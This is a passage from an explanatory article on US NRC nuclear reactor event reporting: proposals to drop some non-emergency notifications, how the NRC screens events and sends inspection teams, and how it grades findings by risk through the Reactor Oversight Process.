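| Major loss of emergency assessment, response or communications | Routine inspection | It must check that the emergency plan would still work |

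Licensees would still have to report five kinds of event promptly, because the staff considered them important to safety: authorised departures from the technical specifications, shutdowns that the specifications require, scrams of a critical reactor, seriously degraded barriers and unanalysed conditions. They could report some of these through an online portal instead of the dedicated telephone line. The portal would send the reports to the duty officer and to the team that studies operating experience.

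The staff's case for removing the first three calls in the table is fairly good. Engineers would still get the full written account, and some of the calls overlap with ones that would stay, since an event that injects emergency cooling water into a running reactor will normally also scram it. But in 2021 the NRC gave such an injection as an example of news that duty officers pass on immediately by telephone.

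The case for removal is weaker for the other three, because those events do not also require an LER. In 2021 the NRC said that it might have to act immediately on a major loss of emergency capability, because a licensee without working assessment equipment or an adequate substitute might be unable to carry out its emergency plan. In 2024 its staff proposed dropping the requirement to report such a loss by phone. The number of these reports had already fallen from hundreds a year to about 50 or 60 after the NRC endorsed clearer industry guidance in 2014. This suggests that better guidance can greatly reduce the burden while keeping the duty in place.

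The proposal would also have done little about the hardest judgements. Licensees had complained about three words in the reporting triggers. The proposal would have removed the lost-function trigger, which contains "could", but kept the triggers containing "seriously" and "significantly", for which the staff offered clearer guidance. Two of the calls it would have ended, about news releases and contaminated patients, concern events that are among the easiest for a licensee to recognise.

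### What the change would save

In their cost analysis, NRC staff estimated a net benefit of about $3.7 million over the life of the rule, in 2023 dollars, with future savings discounted at 7% a year, or about $4.7 million at 3%. To get these figures, they estimated how many notifications each reactor makes in a year, projected them over the years the fleet will operate, and valued the time spent on them at May 2022 labour rates.

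| Who gains or loses | Net effect at 7% | Net effect at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | +$2,200,000 | +$2,910,000 |
| Industry | +$1,717,000 | +$2,123,000 |
| State and local governments | −$253,000 | −$287,000 |

The NRC would save more than the companies that asked for the change. The industry's savings would average less than $20,000 for each of the more than ninety operating reactors over the life of the rule.

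The NRC's analysis shows a net benefit, but its size is uncertain. The NRC ran a simulation that varied the assumptions and found a 90% chance that the net benefit lies between $1.58 million and $6.06 million. The number of notifications per year affected the result most, followed by the industry's labour rate. If plants have fewer events than the staff assumed, the change would eliminate fewer calls and the benefit would be smaller.

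Licensees put much less effort into telephoning the NRC to report an event than into deciding whether they have to call and into the related training and procedures. In 2026 the NRC estimated that reactors and other nuclear facilities spend 281.5 hours a year on 563 event notifications, or half an hour each, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual*.

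The estimate covers administrative costs and savings but does not include the effect of the NRC learning about an event a month or two later. It can therefore satisfy the Commission's condition about costs and benefits without settling the condition about awareness. The staff addressed awareness separately, judging that the NRC would still be able to protect public health and safety.

### Objections inside the agency

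One NRC employee filed a formal nonconcurrence, which records why a staff member will not endorse a paper. The employee objected that dropping the calls went against openness, one of the agency's principles of good regulation, and would shift the work to resident inspectors, which the Commission had forbidden. The employee also argued that the staff had not shown they could make up for the loss of awareness without relying on the residents, and that the proposal had not fully considered new reactor designs.

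The NRC now normally posts a notification on its public website by the next business day. It acknowledged that, under the proposal, headquarters and the public would learn of certain events later, and that those events would no longer appear on the website, in the Operations Center's database or in the system that tracks operating experience. The staff still maintained that the new process would preserve openness. That claim is defensible for events with a licensee event report (LER), which the public could read within about two months. Other events might become public only through a quarterly inspection report, if at all.

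In response to the objection about resident inspectors, the staff said that residents would not have to gather, verify or communicate anything beyond what existing procedures require. The staff expected routine inspections and LERs to keep the agency well enough informed, given how significant the events were. This answer works only if headquarters can accept learning about some events late. If managers still want to know the same day and the licensee has no duty to call, the resident will usually have to tell them. The Commission had ruled out only an "unacceptable" loss of awareness, so the disagreement was largely about how much delay is acceptable.

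Another dissent, an "alternate view" from a member of staff, suggested that the NRC keep the calls about cooling water injections, safety system actuations and lost safety functions, but consider giving licensees longer than eight hours to make them. Plant staff would have less work to do during an event, and headquarters would still learn of it long before an LER arrived. The staff's cost analysis examined two alternatives, extending the deadlines and replacing some calls with LERs, but the staff recommended eliminating the six requirements.

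Under the alternate view, the NRC would also have kept requiring the call about a major loss of emergency capability. Failing that, it would have consulted the states further on whether the change could hamper their efforts to protect people outside the plant. States run much of the emergency response there, and North Carolina had raised a similar concern before the 2000 revision.

The cost analysis recognises that some local governments require the same notifications and would face costs if the federal duty ended, but it concludes that those costs would not outweigh the benefits. However, a cost estimate of about a quarter of a million dollars does little to show whether a county would find out in time that its sirens or communications links had failed. More consultation would have been an easy way to check. The staff had held three public meetings in 2021 and 2022 and received 12 comment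 submissions on an earlier version, none of which changed their recommendations.

### The 2026 proposal

The staff had expected a final rule to take effect in 2026. But in May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which began a much larger rewrite. It required the NRC to review and overhaul its regulations by 23 November 2026. In March 2026 NRC officials said they were on target to meet that deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026).

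The NRC announced the part that concerns event reporting on Friday 11 September. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* called the announcement the agency's latest step to carry out the order. The NRC's *Rulemaking Dockets for 2025* lists this part as *Regulatory Enhancements for Reactor Licensing, Decommissioning, and Operational Oversight* (docket NRC-2025-1138). It covers existing plants and new applicants, on subjects from earthquake design to the money set aside for dismantling old plants.

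The NRC's summary of the proposal has one line on non-emergency events. According to gHale, the rule would "update requirements for reporting nonemergency events at nuclear power plants". Two other items would clarify the rules for reporting defects and reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping. The line on non-emergency events does not identify any calls that would end, so the update might repeal the six calls on the 2024 list, go as far as the institute's petition, lengthen some deadlines, or mostly change how licensees send their reports.

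The 2026 proposal may not be a simple revival of the 2024 text. The 2024 proposal grew out of a petition about one regulation, and the Commission had set limits on it. The 2026 proposal carries out a presidential order to overhaul the agency's rules as a whole. The staff planned 60 days for public comment in 2024, but the NRC allowed 30 for the much broader 2026 package.

Part 53, the NRC's new regulations for advanced reactors, omits most of the calls that the 2024 proposal would have dropped. It keeps the call about a major loss of emergency capability, as the alternate view had recommended for existing plants. This hints at the NRC's current thinking, and the agency could reasonably make the same choice for existing plants, although it doesn't have to.

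The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on 1 September, listed 14 September for publication of the proposal and 31 March 2027 for the final rule, four months after the order's deadline. If the proposal was published on 14 September, the comment period ended in mid-October. Until a final rule takes effect, operators of existing reactors must still make all eleven kinds of non-emergency call.

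## From report to inspection team

When a licensee reports an event, the NRC first uses the report to judge how much danger the event posed, regardless of whether a storm or a careless mechanic caused it. The licensee does not admit fault by reporting. Most events get only a routine follow-up. If the danger looks serious enough, the NRC sends a team to establish what happened, and it decides separately whether the licensee broke any rules.

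### What happens to the call

A call on the dedicated telephone line goes directly to the headquarters operations officer at the Operations Center. If the line is not working, the licensee can use an ordinary or satellite phone, or radio another site that can pass the message on.

The officer needs to know how serious the event is, what state the reactor is in and what might happen next. According to the NRC's training manual, the caller should understand the event and use the proper names of pumps and valves instead of the plant's own jargon. Licensees can prepare with an optional worksheet that follows the usual order of the officer's questions. The NRC has to form its own view of whether the reactor is safe and likely to stay safe. When the NRC revised the manual in 2013, it was keeping recordings of the calls for a month.

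The operations officer then works with a regional duty officer and an emergency officer to alert the NRC managers and specialists who need to know. The vast majority of reports do not activate the agency's emergency response. When one does, staff at headquarters and in the region follow plant readings over the data link. These cover the core and its coolant, conditions inside the containment building, the rate of any radioactive release, and the weather that would carry it. The licensee still runs the plant, and the NRC's main job is to make sure the licensee gives state and local officials sound advice on protecting the public.

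During a serious event, the licensee must keep telling the NRC how well its response is working, and must report immediately if the plant's condition worsens or the emergency class changes. It must also keep a phone line open if the NRC asks.

The Operations Center also emails each notification to NRC staff and posts brief entries on the public website. One entry in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for May 18, 2026* (2026) concerns a notice from Fisher Controls, an equipment supplier in Iowa, under the separate rules on defective parts. It lists an event number, the caller, the officer who took the call, and the times of the event and the notification. The supplier called on 21 April, and the entry appeared again in May after an update.

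A licensee that retracts a notification must explain why. Retractions have no deadline, but the NRC expects one soon after the engineering or management review that led to it.

### What the written report must contain

The LER begins with a short abstract. A narrative follows, which must make sense to someone who knows reactors but has never seen this one. Under 50.73, as the eCFR gives it, the narrative must cover these points where they apply:

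- what the plant was doing beforehand, and which equipment was already out of service and contributed to the event
- the dates and approximate times of what happened
- the cause of each failure or error, if known, and how each failed part broke down
- how someone discovered each problem
- the circumstances behind any human error that was a root cause
- which safety systems started, and whether they did so automatically
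- how long any disabled safety train took to return to service after staff discovered the failure
- the maker and model of each failed part

The licensee must also identify parts and systems by codes from a 1983 engineering standard. These codes help an analyst find every failure of one kind of valve across the fleet, whatever each plant calls it.

After the narrative, the licensee must assess the event's safety consequences and say what other equipment could have done the job of whatever failed. It must then describe its corrective actions, including those meant to make similar events less likely. It must also refer to any earlier similar events it knows of at the same plant and name someone the NRC can telephone.

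In the LER for the generator that a mechanic assembled wrongly 30 days before it failed a test, the licensee would identify the part and its maker, give the date of the faulty work, and explain why the check afterwards missed the mistake. The licensee would also state whether the other generator was available throughout the 30 days, and would have to mention any earlier assembly errors of the same kind. That may be the most awkward disclosure, because a repeated error suggests that the last corrective actions did not work.

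The words "if known" allow a licensee to file on time without having found every cause. For an unusually complex or significant event, the NRC can issue a written demand for more information, which the licensee must send as a supplement.

### How the NRC reviews and closes an LER

A group of technical experts at headquarters reads the LERs for signs of weakness in a plant's design, operation or equipment. If they find a problem, they arrange inspections with the regional office or warn other plants that might share it. They forward LERs about the most serious matters, such as a major design deficiency, to be considered for an annual report to Congress on abnormal occurrences.

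Inspectors also check each LER against what they can see at the plant. The NRC's Inspection Procedure 71153 directs them to verify that the report is accurate and complete, and to decide whether the corrective actions are appropriate. They also check that the licensee is making the required notifications and reports. When they are satisfied, they record the LER as closed in an inspection report, with or without a finding. The NRC grades any finding by colour.

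The LER usually arrives too late to affect whether the NRC sends a team. The licensee has 60 days to write it, while regional staff should normally document their decision about a team within seven days. The staff have to rely on the call, what the resident inspectors learn at the site, and their own questions to the licensee. The LER is more useful afterwards, when inspectors can compare the licensee's considered account with their own.

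### Screening the event

Two documents govern the decision to send a team. The NRC (2023) sets the policy in Management Directive 8.3, which covers reactors and other licensed facilities. The NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023), Chapter 0309 of its inspection manual, adds the procedures and forms that regional staff use for reactors.

Staff begin with eight criteria. If an event meets any one of them, an analyst estimates its risk:

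1. The plant operated outside its design basis.
2. There was a major deficiency in design, construction or operation that other plants might share.
3. The fuel, the cooling system's pressure boundary or the containment lost integrity to a significant degree.
4. The plant lost a safety function, or several failures occurred in systems that were responding to a real event.
5. The event might have other adverse implications for other plants.
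6. Systems interacted in a significant and unexpected way.
7. Safety equipment failed repeatedly, or there were repeated problems in operations.
8. The event raised questions or concerns about how the licensee was operating the plant.

Some of these are very broad. Almost any mishap could raise a "question" about the licensee's performance, so the chapter also lists events that generally need no evaluation unless something else made them worse. They include uncomplicated scrams, isolated test failures, instruments found out of calibration during a periodic test, and a loss of spent fuel pool cooling that barely warms the water. Staff can also ignore equipment that was out of service only for properly managed maintenance.

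This evaluation therefore has a higher threshold than a report. The operator must call the NRC after every unplanned scram of a critical reactor, but if everything else worked as it should, the NRC will probably not fill in the evaluation form.

Probability models handle some dangers badly, including radiation exposure, intruders and confusion during an emergency. The chapter therefore has a second set of criteria for these, which lead to a type of team without a risk estimate. Staff must consider the highest type, an incident investigation team, if the event led to a site area emergency, if the plant exceeded a safety limit, or if an intruder got into the protected area. They should consider an augmented inspection team if tampering with important safety or security equipment is confirmed. A special inspection is the starting point if the licensee failed to classify an emergency or notify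 the authorities, if a weapon was lost or stolen, or if a large spill of radioactive liquid, typically over 100,000 gallons, could reach groundwater.

Another criterion for a special inspection is that the licensee has reported an event by telephone under 50.72 and the NRC expects the event to cause significant public or government concern. If the NRC stops requiring licensees to call about news releases, as its staff proposed in 2024, some events that worry the public might no longer meet this criterion as written. The agency could still inspect, because the chapter separately allows staff to consider public interest and openness.

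### Conditional core damage probability

For an event that passes the first screening, the main measure is the conditional core damage probability, the estimated chance that the event would have ended in core damage given what failed or was out of service. Analysts treat those failures as certain. They give the equipment that still worked its normal chance of failing, because it could have failed too.

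Under the directive, the estimate measures the loss of the plant's layers of protection, whether or not the licensee performed badly. When the NRC later grades the licensee's own deficiencies, it uses a different measure, the change in core damage frequency.

The directive pairs ranges of probability with types of response:

| Conditional core damage probability | Response options |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) | No additional inspection |
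| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | No additional inspection, or a special inspection |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Special inspection or augmented inspection team |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Augmented inspection team or incident investigation team |
| Above 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | Incident investigation team |

"No additional inspection" means no special team. The resident inspectors can still follow up the event as part of their routine work.

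The options overlap on purpose, because information is incomplete in the first days and a risk estimate may be wrong by a large factor. Managers can choose the larger team if, for instance, the cause is still unknown, or the smaller one if the estimate rests on pessimistic assumptions. The directive tells analysts to identify the sequences of failures that contribute most to the risk, state how confident they are in the probabilities they assumed, and test how much the doubtful ones affect the estimate. If the models cannot produce a sensible number, staff use the written criteria instead.

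When an event affects the containment, analysts also estimate, if they can, the chance of a large, early release of radioactivity. The ranges for this are ten times lower than those for core damage, so a 1 in 200,000 chance of such a release puts an event in the same row as a 1 in 20,000 chance of core damage.

Staff use the same ranges for faults that have not yet caused an event, such as a generator that would not have run if the plant had needed it. The analyst estimates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. The directive calls this "a fundamentally different concept", but allows the same guidelines because managers need a way to compare such faults with events.

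These ranges come from the May 2023 directive and the December 2023 edition of chapter 0309. As of 28 August 2026, the current edition of the chapter was the one dated 28 May 2025 (NRC, 2026). The chapter implements the directive, so a change to the ranges would normally begin in the directive, but anyone relying on an exact threshold should check it against the 2025 edition.

### A worked example

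Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid and the reactor scrams. The plant has two diesel generators. If both fail, one pump driven by the reactor's steam can still supply cooling water for a while. The probabilities below are round numbers for illustration, and a real plant has more equipment.

- The plant loses outside power: 1, because it happened.
- The first generator fails: 0.05.
- The second generator also fails: 0.1. This is higher than 0.05 because whatever stopped the first generator may also stop the second.
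- The steam-driven pump fails: 0.05.
- Staff cannot restore power from any source before the core overheats: 0.2.

Core damage by this route requires all of these things to happen, so the analyst multiplies them:

1 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.00005

That is 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 20,000, which falls in the range for a special inspection or an augmented inspection team. The result is the same even if both generators started without trouble and the core never came close to overheating.

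Small changes in the facts can move the event to another row:

| Situation | Calculation | Result | Response options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both generators available when the storm hits | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Special or augmented |
| One generator already dismantled for maintenance | 1 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Augmented or incident investigation |
| Both generators available, and the grid is ready to reconnect within minutes | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | None or special |

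The maintenance in the second row may have been lawful, but it still raises the estimate tenfold because the plant had less protection on the day of the storm. Uncertainty about the condition of equipment can have a similar effect. If the analyst has reason to think that the steam-driven pump was in poor condition, with a chance of failure nearer 0.2, the first result rises to 2 × 10⁻⁴, which also brings an incident investigation team into consideration.

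The probability is conditional because the analyst takes the loss of outside power as given and doesn't discount for how rarely it happens. If the plant lost outside power once every 30 years on average, the yearly probability of core damage by this route would be about 1.7 in a million, one-thirtieth of the conditional figure. A full analysis would also add other routes. For example, the steam-driven pump might start and run properly but then stop when the batteries that control it ran down.

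### Who makes the decision

A risk analyst in the regional office makes the first estimate. If the estimate reaches 10⁻⁵ for core damage, or 10⁻⁶ for a large early release, the region must bring in headquarters, where other analysts make their own evaluation. If the two groups cannot agree and the difference could change the response, they must explain it to the managers who will decide.

The regional administrator, who heads the regional office, can order a special inspection without consulting anyone. If the choice is between a special inspection and an augmented team, the administrator still decides but must first consult the directors of the headquarters offices for reactor regulation and for security and incident response. If an incident investigation team is a possibility, those directors make a recommendation and the executive director for operations, the NRC's most senior staff official,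 decides. The executive director also settles disagreements between offices. These arrangements predate the 2026 reorganisation, which may have changed which offices take part.

Because a larger team needs more senior approval, the region has some incentive to settle for the response it can order itself. The numerical trigger for involving headquarters limits this problem, but only if the region's first estimate is sound.

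### The three kinds of team

| | Special inspection | Augmented inspection team | Incident investigation team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads and takes part | Inspectors from the region, generally without outside help | Regional inspectors, with added experts from headquarters, other regions or contractors | A senior NRC executive and technical experts, chosen by the executive director |
| Reports to | Regional administrator | Regional administrator | Executive director for operations |
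| Independence | Members may have inspected or helped license the plant before | Members may have inspected or helped license the plant before | As far as possible, no significant earlier role in licensing or inspecting the plant |
| Start | As soon as practicable once the plant is safe and stable | As soon as practicable once the plant is safe and stable | The same, but only after any NRC emergency response has ended |
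| Output | Inspection report | Inspection report | Interim reports, then a published final report within 45 days of the team's activation, unless the executive director allows longer |

A special inspection aims to promptly share the facts and causes of a significant event and identify what should happen next, according to *Special Inspection*, the NRC procedure that inspectors follow. A written charter sets the scope, and managers can change it if the team discovers something new.

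At reactors, the charter for a special inspection or an augmented inspection team covers the licensee's immediate fixes but not its long-term corrective actions. According to the directive, assessing those would delay the fact-finding and burden the licensee unnecessarily. Other inspectors review them later.

The incident investigation team is more independent because it may have to criticise the NRC. It must consider whether the agency's actions before and during the event were timely and adequate, which would be awkward for people who had inspected the plant or approved its licence. Its leader controls which equipment and areas at the plant stay under quarantine to preserve evidence, although the licensee must still be able to carry out necessary maintenance. Professional stenographers take down the formal interviews. The team normally briefs the Commission about a week after it delivers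 its final report. The executive director then assigns follow-up work to NRC offices, with the Commission's approval, and must account for every finding, including those that need no action.

The directive forbids this team from assessing specific violations, and the team does not decide whether the reactor may restart. Both restrictions help keep the search for causes separate from punishment. The separation is incomplete because other NRC staff can use the facts the team publishes. For special inspections and augmented teams, enforcement follows the NRC's normal procedures. Inspectors must refer suspected deliberate wrongdoing to a separate allegations process, whether or not the NRC sends a team.

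A plant can sometimes restart while a team is still working. If there are significant safety concerns, the regional administrator can issue a letter recording the licensee's commitments, such as a promise not to restart without the NRC's agreement. When an event leads to an incident investigation team, the region needs the executive director's agreement before it accepts the licensee's decision to restart. For the most serious accidents, the executive director can recommend that the Commission appoint an independent accident review group, alongside the team or in its place.

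### Recent special inspections

Hope Creek in New Jersey has four emergency diesel generators. On 31 January 2025 one of them had a problem, and on 20 February operators declared it inoperable after finding water in its lubricating oil following planned maintenance. The plant's owner was already investigating, but the NRC announced a special inspection on 25 February because the problem had recurred, according to Nuclear News' *NRC begins special inspection at Hope Creek* (2025).

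Because of the single-failure exemption, one failed generator out of four would not normally have required a telephone report of a lost safety function. The NRC was interested because the failure recurred, and repeated failure of safety equipment is one of the eight screening criteria. A system that relied only on telephone reports might have missed this case or found it much later. The NRC can also notice patterns through its resident inspectors and the licensee's own fault records.

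The Quad Cities plant in Illinois had two special inspections in quick succession. The NRC (2025) announced the first on 12 May to examine why vacuum breakers, which help protect the containment structure in an accident, had been inoperable. Workers had not reopened certain valves after a test during a refuelling outage.

A week after that announcement, on 19 May, operators manually scrammed the plant's first reactor. A degraded battery belonging to the second reactor had caused a power loss that affected the pumps supplying the first reactor with water, and its water level fell. Constellation, which runs the plant, told the NRC that its staff had followed their emergency procedures. On 3 June, 15 days after the scram, the NRC announced a special inspection of this and another battery problem, as Nuclear News' *NRC begins special inspection at Constellation's Quad Cities plant* (2025) reports.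 Neither event affected the health of workers or the public.

The NRC can take much longer. At the South Texas Project, one reactor shut down unexpectedly on 12 May 2024 because a transformer that supplied outside power had shut down. On 24 July a fire in an electrical switchyard caused the other reactor to shut down unexpectedly. Safety equipment behaved unexpectedly both times. On 9 September, nearly seven weeks after the fire, the NRC (2024) announced a single special inspection of both events. The seven-day target applies to documenting the decision, and the chapter sets no equivalent deadline for starting work at the site.

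On 3 March 2026, the NRC (2026) announced another special inspection at Hope Creek, this time after the plant lost outside power in a winter storm. The plant was not to blame for the storm, but losing power tested its generators and the people who run them.

### How often the NRC sends a team

The NRC sends an inspection team in response to very few of the roughly 563 event notifications it receives a year, some of which come from facilities other than reactors. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Processes for Deploying Reactive Inspection* (2023) counted 112 evaluations of reactor events from January 2018 to July 2022, 10 of which led to special inspections. The auditors also found 28 evaluations that staff had filed under the wrong label, which led to three more special inspections. None of the 140 evaluations led the NRC to send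 an augmented inspection team or an incident investigation team to a reactor.

That is fewer than three reactive inspections a year, compared with about 14 a year from 2006 to 2012. The fall could mean that plants became safer or that staff became more reluctant to send teams, and the records from this period make it hard to tell which happened.

The auditors checked whether each of the 112 forms contained enough information for an outsider to follow the decision. On 55, staff had not properly justified all the relevant "no" answers to the screening questions. On 48, they had not adequately described the technical specifications involved, even though violations of these often lead to escalated enforcement later. On 39, they had not given enough detail about the reactor's operating state. A later reviewer therefore often could not have confirmed that the NRC was right not to send an inspection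 team, though this does not prove that any decision was wrong.

Practice also differed between regions. The north-eastern region evaluated 16 events and inspected none, while the Midwestern region evaluated 21 and inspected four. Two regions kept their own lists of events that needed no evaluation. Some variation is natural because the regions oversee different plants, but it is hard to separate from differences in how staff applied the criteria.

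Staff had marked all but one of the 140 forms as non-public. NRC managers told the auditors that releasing the forms would not benefit the public, but the agency changed its practice in December 2023. According to the NRC's *Change Notice 23-036* (2023), the revised chapter introduced the seven-day limit, added examples and provided for the release of decisions that contain no sensitive information. If there is a related inspection report, the NRC releases the decision at the same time, so the public may still wait some time to learn why the agency did or did not send a team.

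The auditors had also found that the NRC never checked whether its screening guidance worked. According to the NRC's *Status of Recommendations* (2024), the agency agreed to review the directive every five years, starting in January 2025. Reviewers are to check whether past decisions about teams followed the guidance.

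## How inspection findings are graded by risk

Any consequences an event has for a licensee usually come through the Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC's programme for inspecting operating reactors and matching its scrutiny to each plant's performance. The process began in April 2000. The NRC's executive director for operations, King (2026), recalls in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that it replaced a system of periodic appraisals that critics thought inconsistent, subjective and opaque. The NRC now sorts problems into seven "cornerstones": events that could start an accident, the systems that respond to one, the barriers around radioactive material, emergency preparedness, radiation safety for workers, radiation safety for the public, and security.

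Inspectors may find a problem while checking an LER, during a special inspection or on a routine walk round the plant. In each case they first ask whether the licensee is to blame.

### What counts as a performance deficiency

A performance deficiency is a licensee's failure to meet a requirement or standard when it could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). If a storm cuts off the grid and a generator then fails because the maintenance instructions left out a step, the generator failure probably qualifies, but the storm does not.

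The deficiency is the licensee's mistake, not the equipment failure that results from it. *Significance Determination Process* (2026), the chapter of the NRC's inspection manual that governs grading, gives the example of a pump that doesn't work because the licensee never wrote an adequate maintenance procedure. The deficiency is the lack of an adequate procedure. If a pump fails and nobody performed badly, the NRC doesn't assign the failure a colour, however dangerous it was. The NRC can still respond in other ways, such as by changing its regulations.

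Inspectors then decide whether the deficiency is more than minor, and it becomes a finding only if it is. Since 18 May 2026 the test has been whether the deficiency had some actual impact, which the manual defines separately for each cornerstone. A mistake that causes an unplanned scram is more than minor, but one that might have made the plant less reliable in future generally is not. A design error is more than minor if it leaves a safety pump inoperable, but minor if it only reduces the pump's spare capacity. If a safety system stayed in working order only because the licensee repaired it or took compensatory measures, the deficiency is a green finding, but if the system would have worked anyway, the deficiency is minor.

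The licensee must correct minor violations too. Inspectors may drop an issue when it is unclear whether a requirement applied, finding out would take a lot of work, and the answer would matter little to safety.

### From a deficiency to a colour

Inspectors answer screening questions for the relevant cornerstone, and these are enough to grade most findings green. For the rest, an analyst usually estimates how much the deficiency raised the yearly chance of core damage, known as the change in core damage frequency. If the finding involves the containment, the analyst can also use the change in the frequency of a large, early release of radioactivity.

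| Colour | Safety significance | Change in core damage frequency, per year | Change in large early release frequency, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) | Up to 10⁻⁷ |
| White | Low | Above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁷, up to 10⁻⁶ |
| Yellow | Moderate | Above 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻⁴ | Above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ |
| Red | High | Above 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | Above 10⁻⁵ |

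These figures do not suit every cornerstone. A flawed emergency plan, for example, does not make core damage more likely, so the NRC grades it with written criteria.

Suppose a plant's normal core damage frequency is 1 in 100,000 per year. Because of bad maintenance, a pump is out of action for 30 days, and during that time the frequency is 5 in 100,000 per year. The increase is 4 in 100,000 per year, but it lasted for only 30 days of the year:

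(0.00005 − 0.00001) × 30 ÷ 365 = 0.0000033

That is about 3.3 in a million, so the finding is white. It would have been green if the same mistake had disabled the pump for nine days, and yellow if it had disabled it for 100 days. The NRC calls this period the exposure time and includes any repair time when the pump could not do its job. The exposure time can therefore differ from the period the licensee uses to decide whether it must report the failure.

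This measure differs from the conditional core damage probability, which the NRC uses when deciding whether to send a team. It counts only the risk from what the licensee did wrong, averaged over a year in which the plant might never have needed the equipment. A frightening event can therefore lead to a green finding or no finding at all.

White findings are rare. The NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* counts 364 reactor violations at the lowest level (green or severity level IV) in fiscal year 2025, and seven linked to white findings. It lists none linked to yellow or red findings from 2023 to 2025, though the NRC does not disclose details of the more serious security cases.

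Two of the white cases in 2025 involved emergency diesel generators. At Waterford, in Louisiana, poor maintenance instructions had left a generator inoperable. At Hope Creek, the licensee had failed to promptly find and correct water in a generator's lubricating oil, the problem that led to the special inspection that February.

### Panels, conferences and appeals

An inspector can settle a green finding, but a panel of NRC managers must review anything that looks more serious. If the panel decides that the finding is green, the review ends. Otherwise the NRC tells the licensee the finding's preliminary colour, and the licensee can respond in writing or at a public meeting called a regulatory conference. The panel considers the response and the NRC issues a final decision, which the licensee can appeal on limited grounds.

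Since May 2026, NRC staff have also been able to call the licensee before issuing a preliminary decision. If the licensee has nothing to add, the NRC can go directly to a final decision. The agency aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem.

### Performance indicators

The NRC assesses a plant using both inspection findings and a set of performance indicators, which licensees calculate and submit every quarter. The scrams that a licensee reports by telephone count towards one indicator, and the lost safety functions that it reports in LERs count towards another. Each indicator has thresholds at which it changes from green to white or worse.

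The indicators can reveal problems that findings miss. Four scrams with unrelated causes might produce no finding above green, and perhaps none at all, but together they suggest that the plant is not running well. A count of scrams is also hard to dispute. If an indicator returns to green before the NRC has completed the follow-up inspection, the agency issues a matching finding to keep the problem on the record.

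Almost all indicators are now green. King reports that the average number above green each year was 86% lower from 2015 to 2024 than from 2000 to 2014, and that all of those in the later period concerned plant transients (sudden disturbances such as scrams). Indicators that are nearly always green are little use for distinguishing good plants from mediocre ones. NRC staff began to design a new set in 2025 but gave up after the industry told them the agency already had the data it needed. They planned instead to review the existing indicators one at a time from January 2026, so the list may change.

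### The Action Matrix

The NRC combines the findings and indicators in a table called the Action Matrix, which determines how closely it watches each plant. The columns below follow the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (May 2026).

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Everything is green, or the only whites are findings that the licensee identified itself | Routine inspection only |
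| 2. Regulatory response | One or more other whites | Inspects the licensee's analysis of the causes |
| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow | Also checks for itself how far the problem extends |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | Two or more yellows, or one red | Inspects widely, assesses the safety culture and obtains written commitments |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC is no longer reasonably sure that the licensee can or will run the plant safely | Orders the plant to shut down |

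In Column 1, the licensee deals with problems through its own corrective action programme. In Column 2, it must also analyse the cause of each white result and, if several fall under one cornerstone, what they have in common. An NRC manager then discusses the fixes with the licensee, sometimes just by telephone.

Once a plant reaches Column 3, the NRC also looks at the licensee's organisation. The licensee must consider whether its safety culture (the attitudes and habits that determine how seriously staff take safety) contributed to the problem. If inspectors find a weakness that the licensee missed, the NRC may ask for an independent assessment. The regional administrator or a deputy normally discusses the plant's performance with the licensee in public. After three years in Column 3, the licensee may have to explain itself to the Commission.

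A licensee in Column 4 would normally meet the Commission within six months and pay for an outside review of its safety culture. The NRC may also issue an order at this stage, including an order to shut down. It sets out the licensee's commitments in a letter, and the plant stays in the column until inspectors confirm that the licensee has met them, even if every finding has already been closed. The NRC can then keep up some of the extra scrutiny for two more years.

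No number of findings automatically puts a plant in Column 5. The manual's examples of reasons to place one there include several serious violations, loss of confidence that the plant still matches its design, and repeated failure by managers to fix significant problems. Most plants would pass through Column 4 first, but the NRC can skip that step. A separate process covers plants already shut down because of serious performance problems.

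*Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the Commission's decision in January 2026 to make the matrix more lenient. Several whites can no longer move a plant into Column 3, and whites that licensees identify themselves no longer count, though inspectors still follow them up. The second change gives licensees a reason to look for their own faults, which is sensible in a system that depends so much on self-reporting. The first is harder to defend, because several whites in a short time may point to a wider decline at the plant, and the NRC will now respond to them with its lightest form of extra inspection.

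### Weaknesses in the grading

Unlike the ranges for sending a team, the colour bands do not overlap, so a small change in one assumption can change the colour. The plant in the earlier storm example loses outside power once every 30 years on average. With one of its two generators out of service, the yearly chance of core damage from losing outside power rises from about 1.7 to 17 in a million. If bad maintenance put the generator out of service for 30 days, the increase over the year is about 1.2 in a million, which is white. Nobody can know the true frequency precisely enough to rule out one loss of power every 40 years instead, and at that frequency the increase is about 0.9 in a million, which is green.

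The NRC says its decisions are "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based", meaning staff weigh other evidence along with the calculated risk. They can also use a separate method based on qualitative criteria when the risk models do not fit the case.

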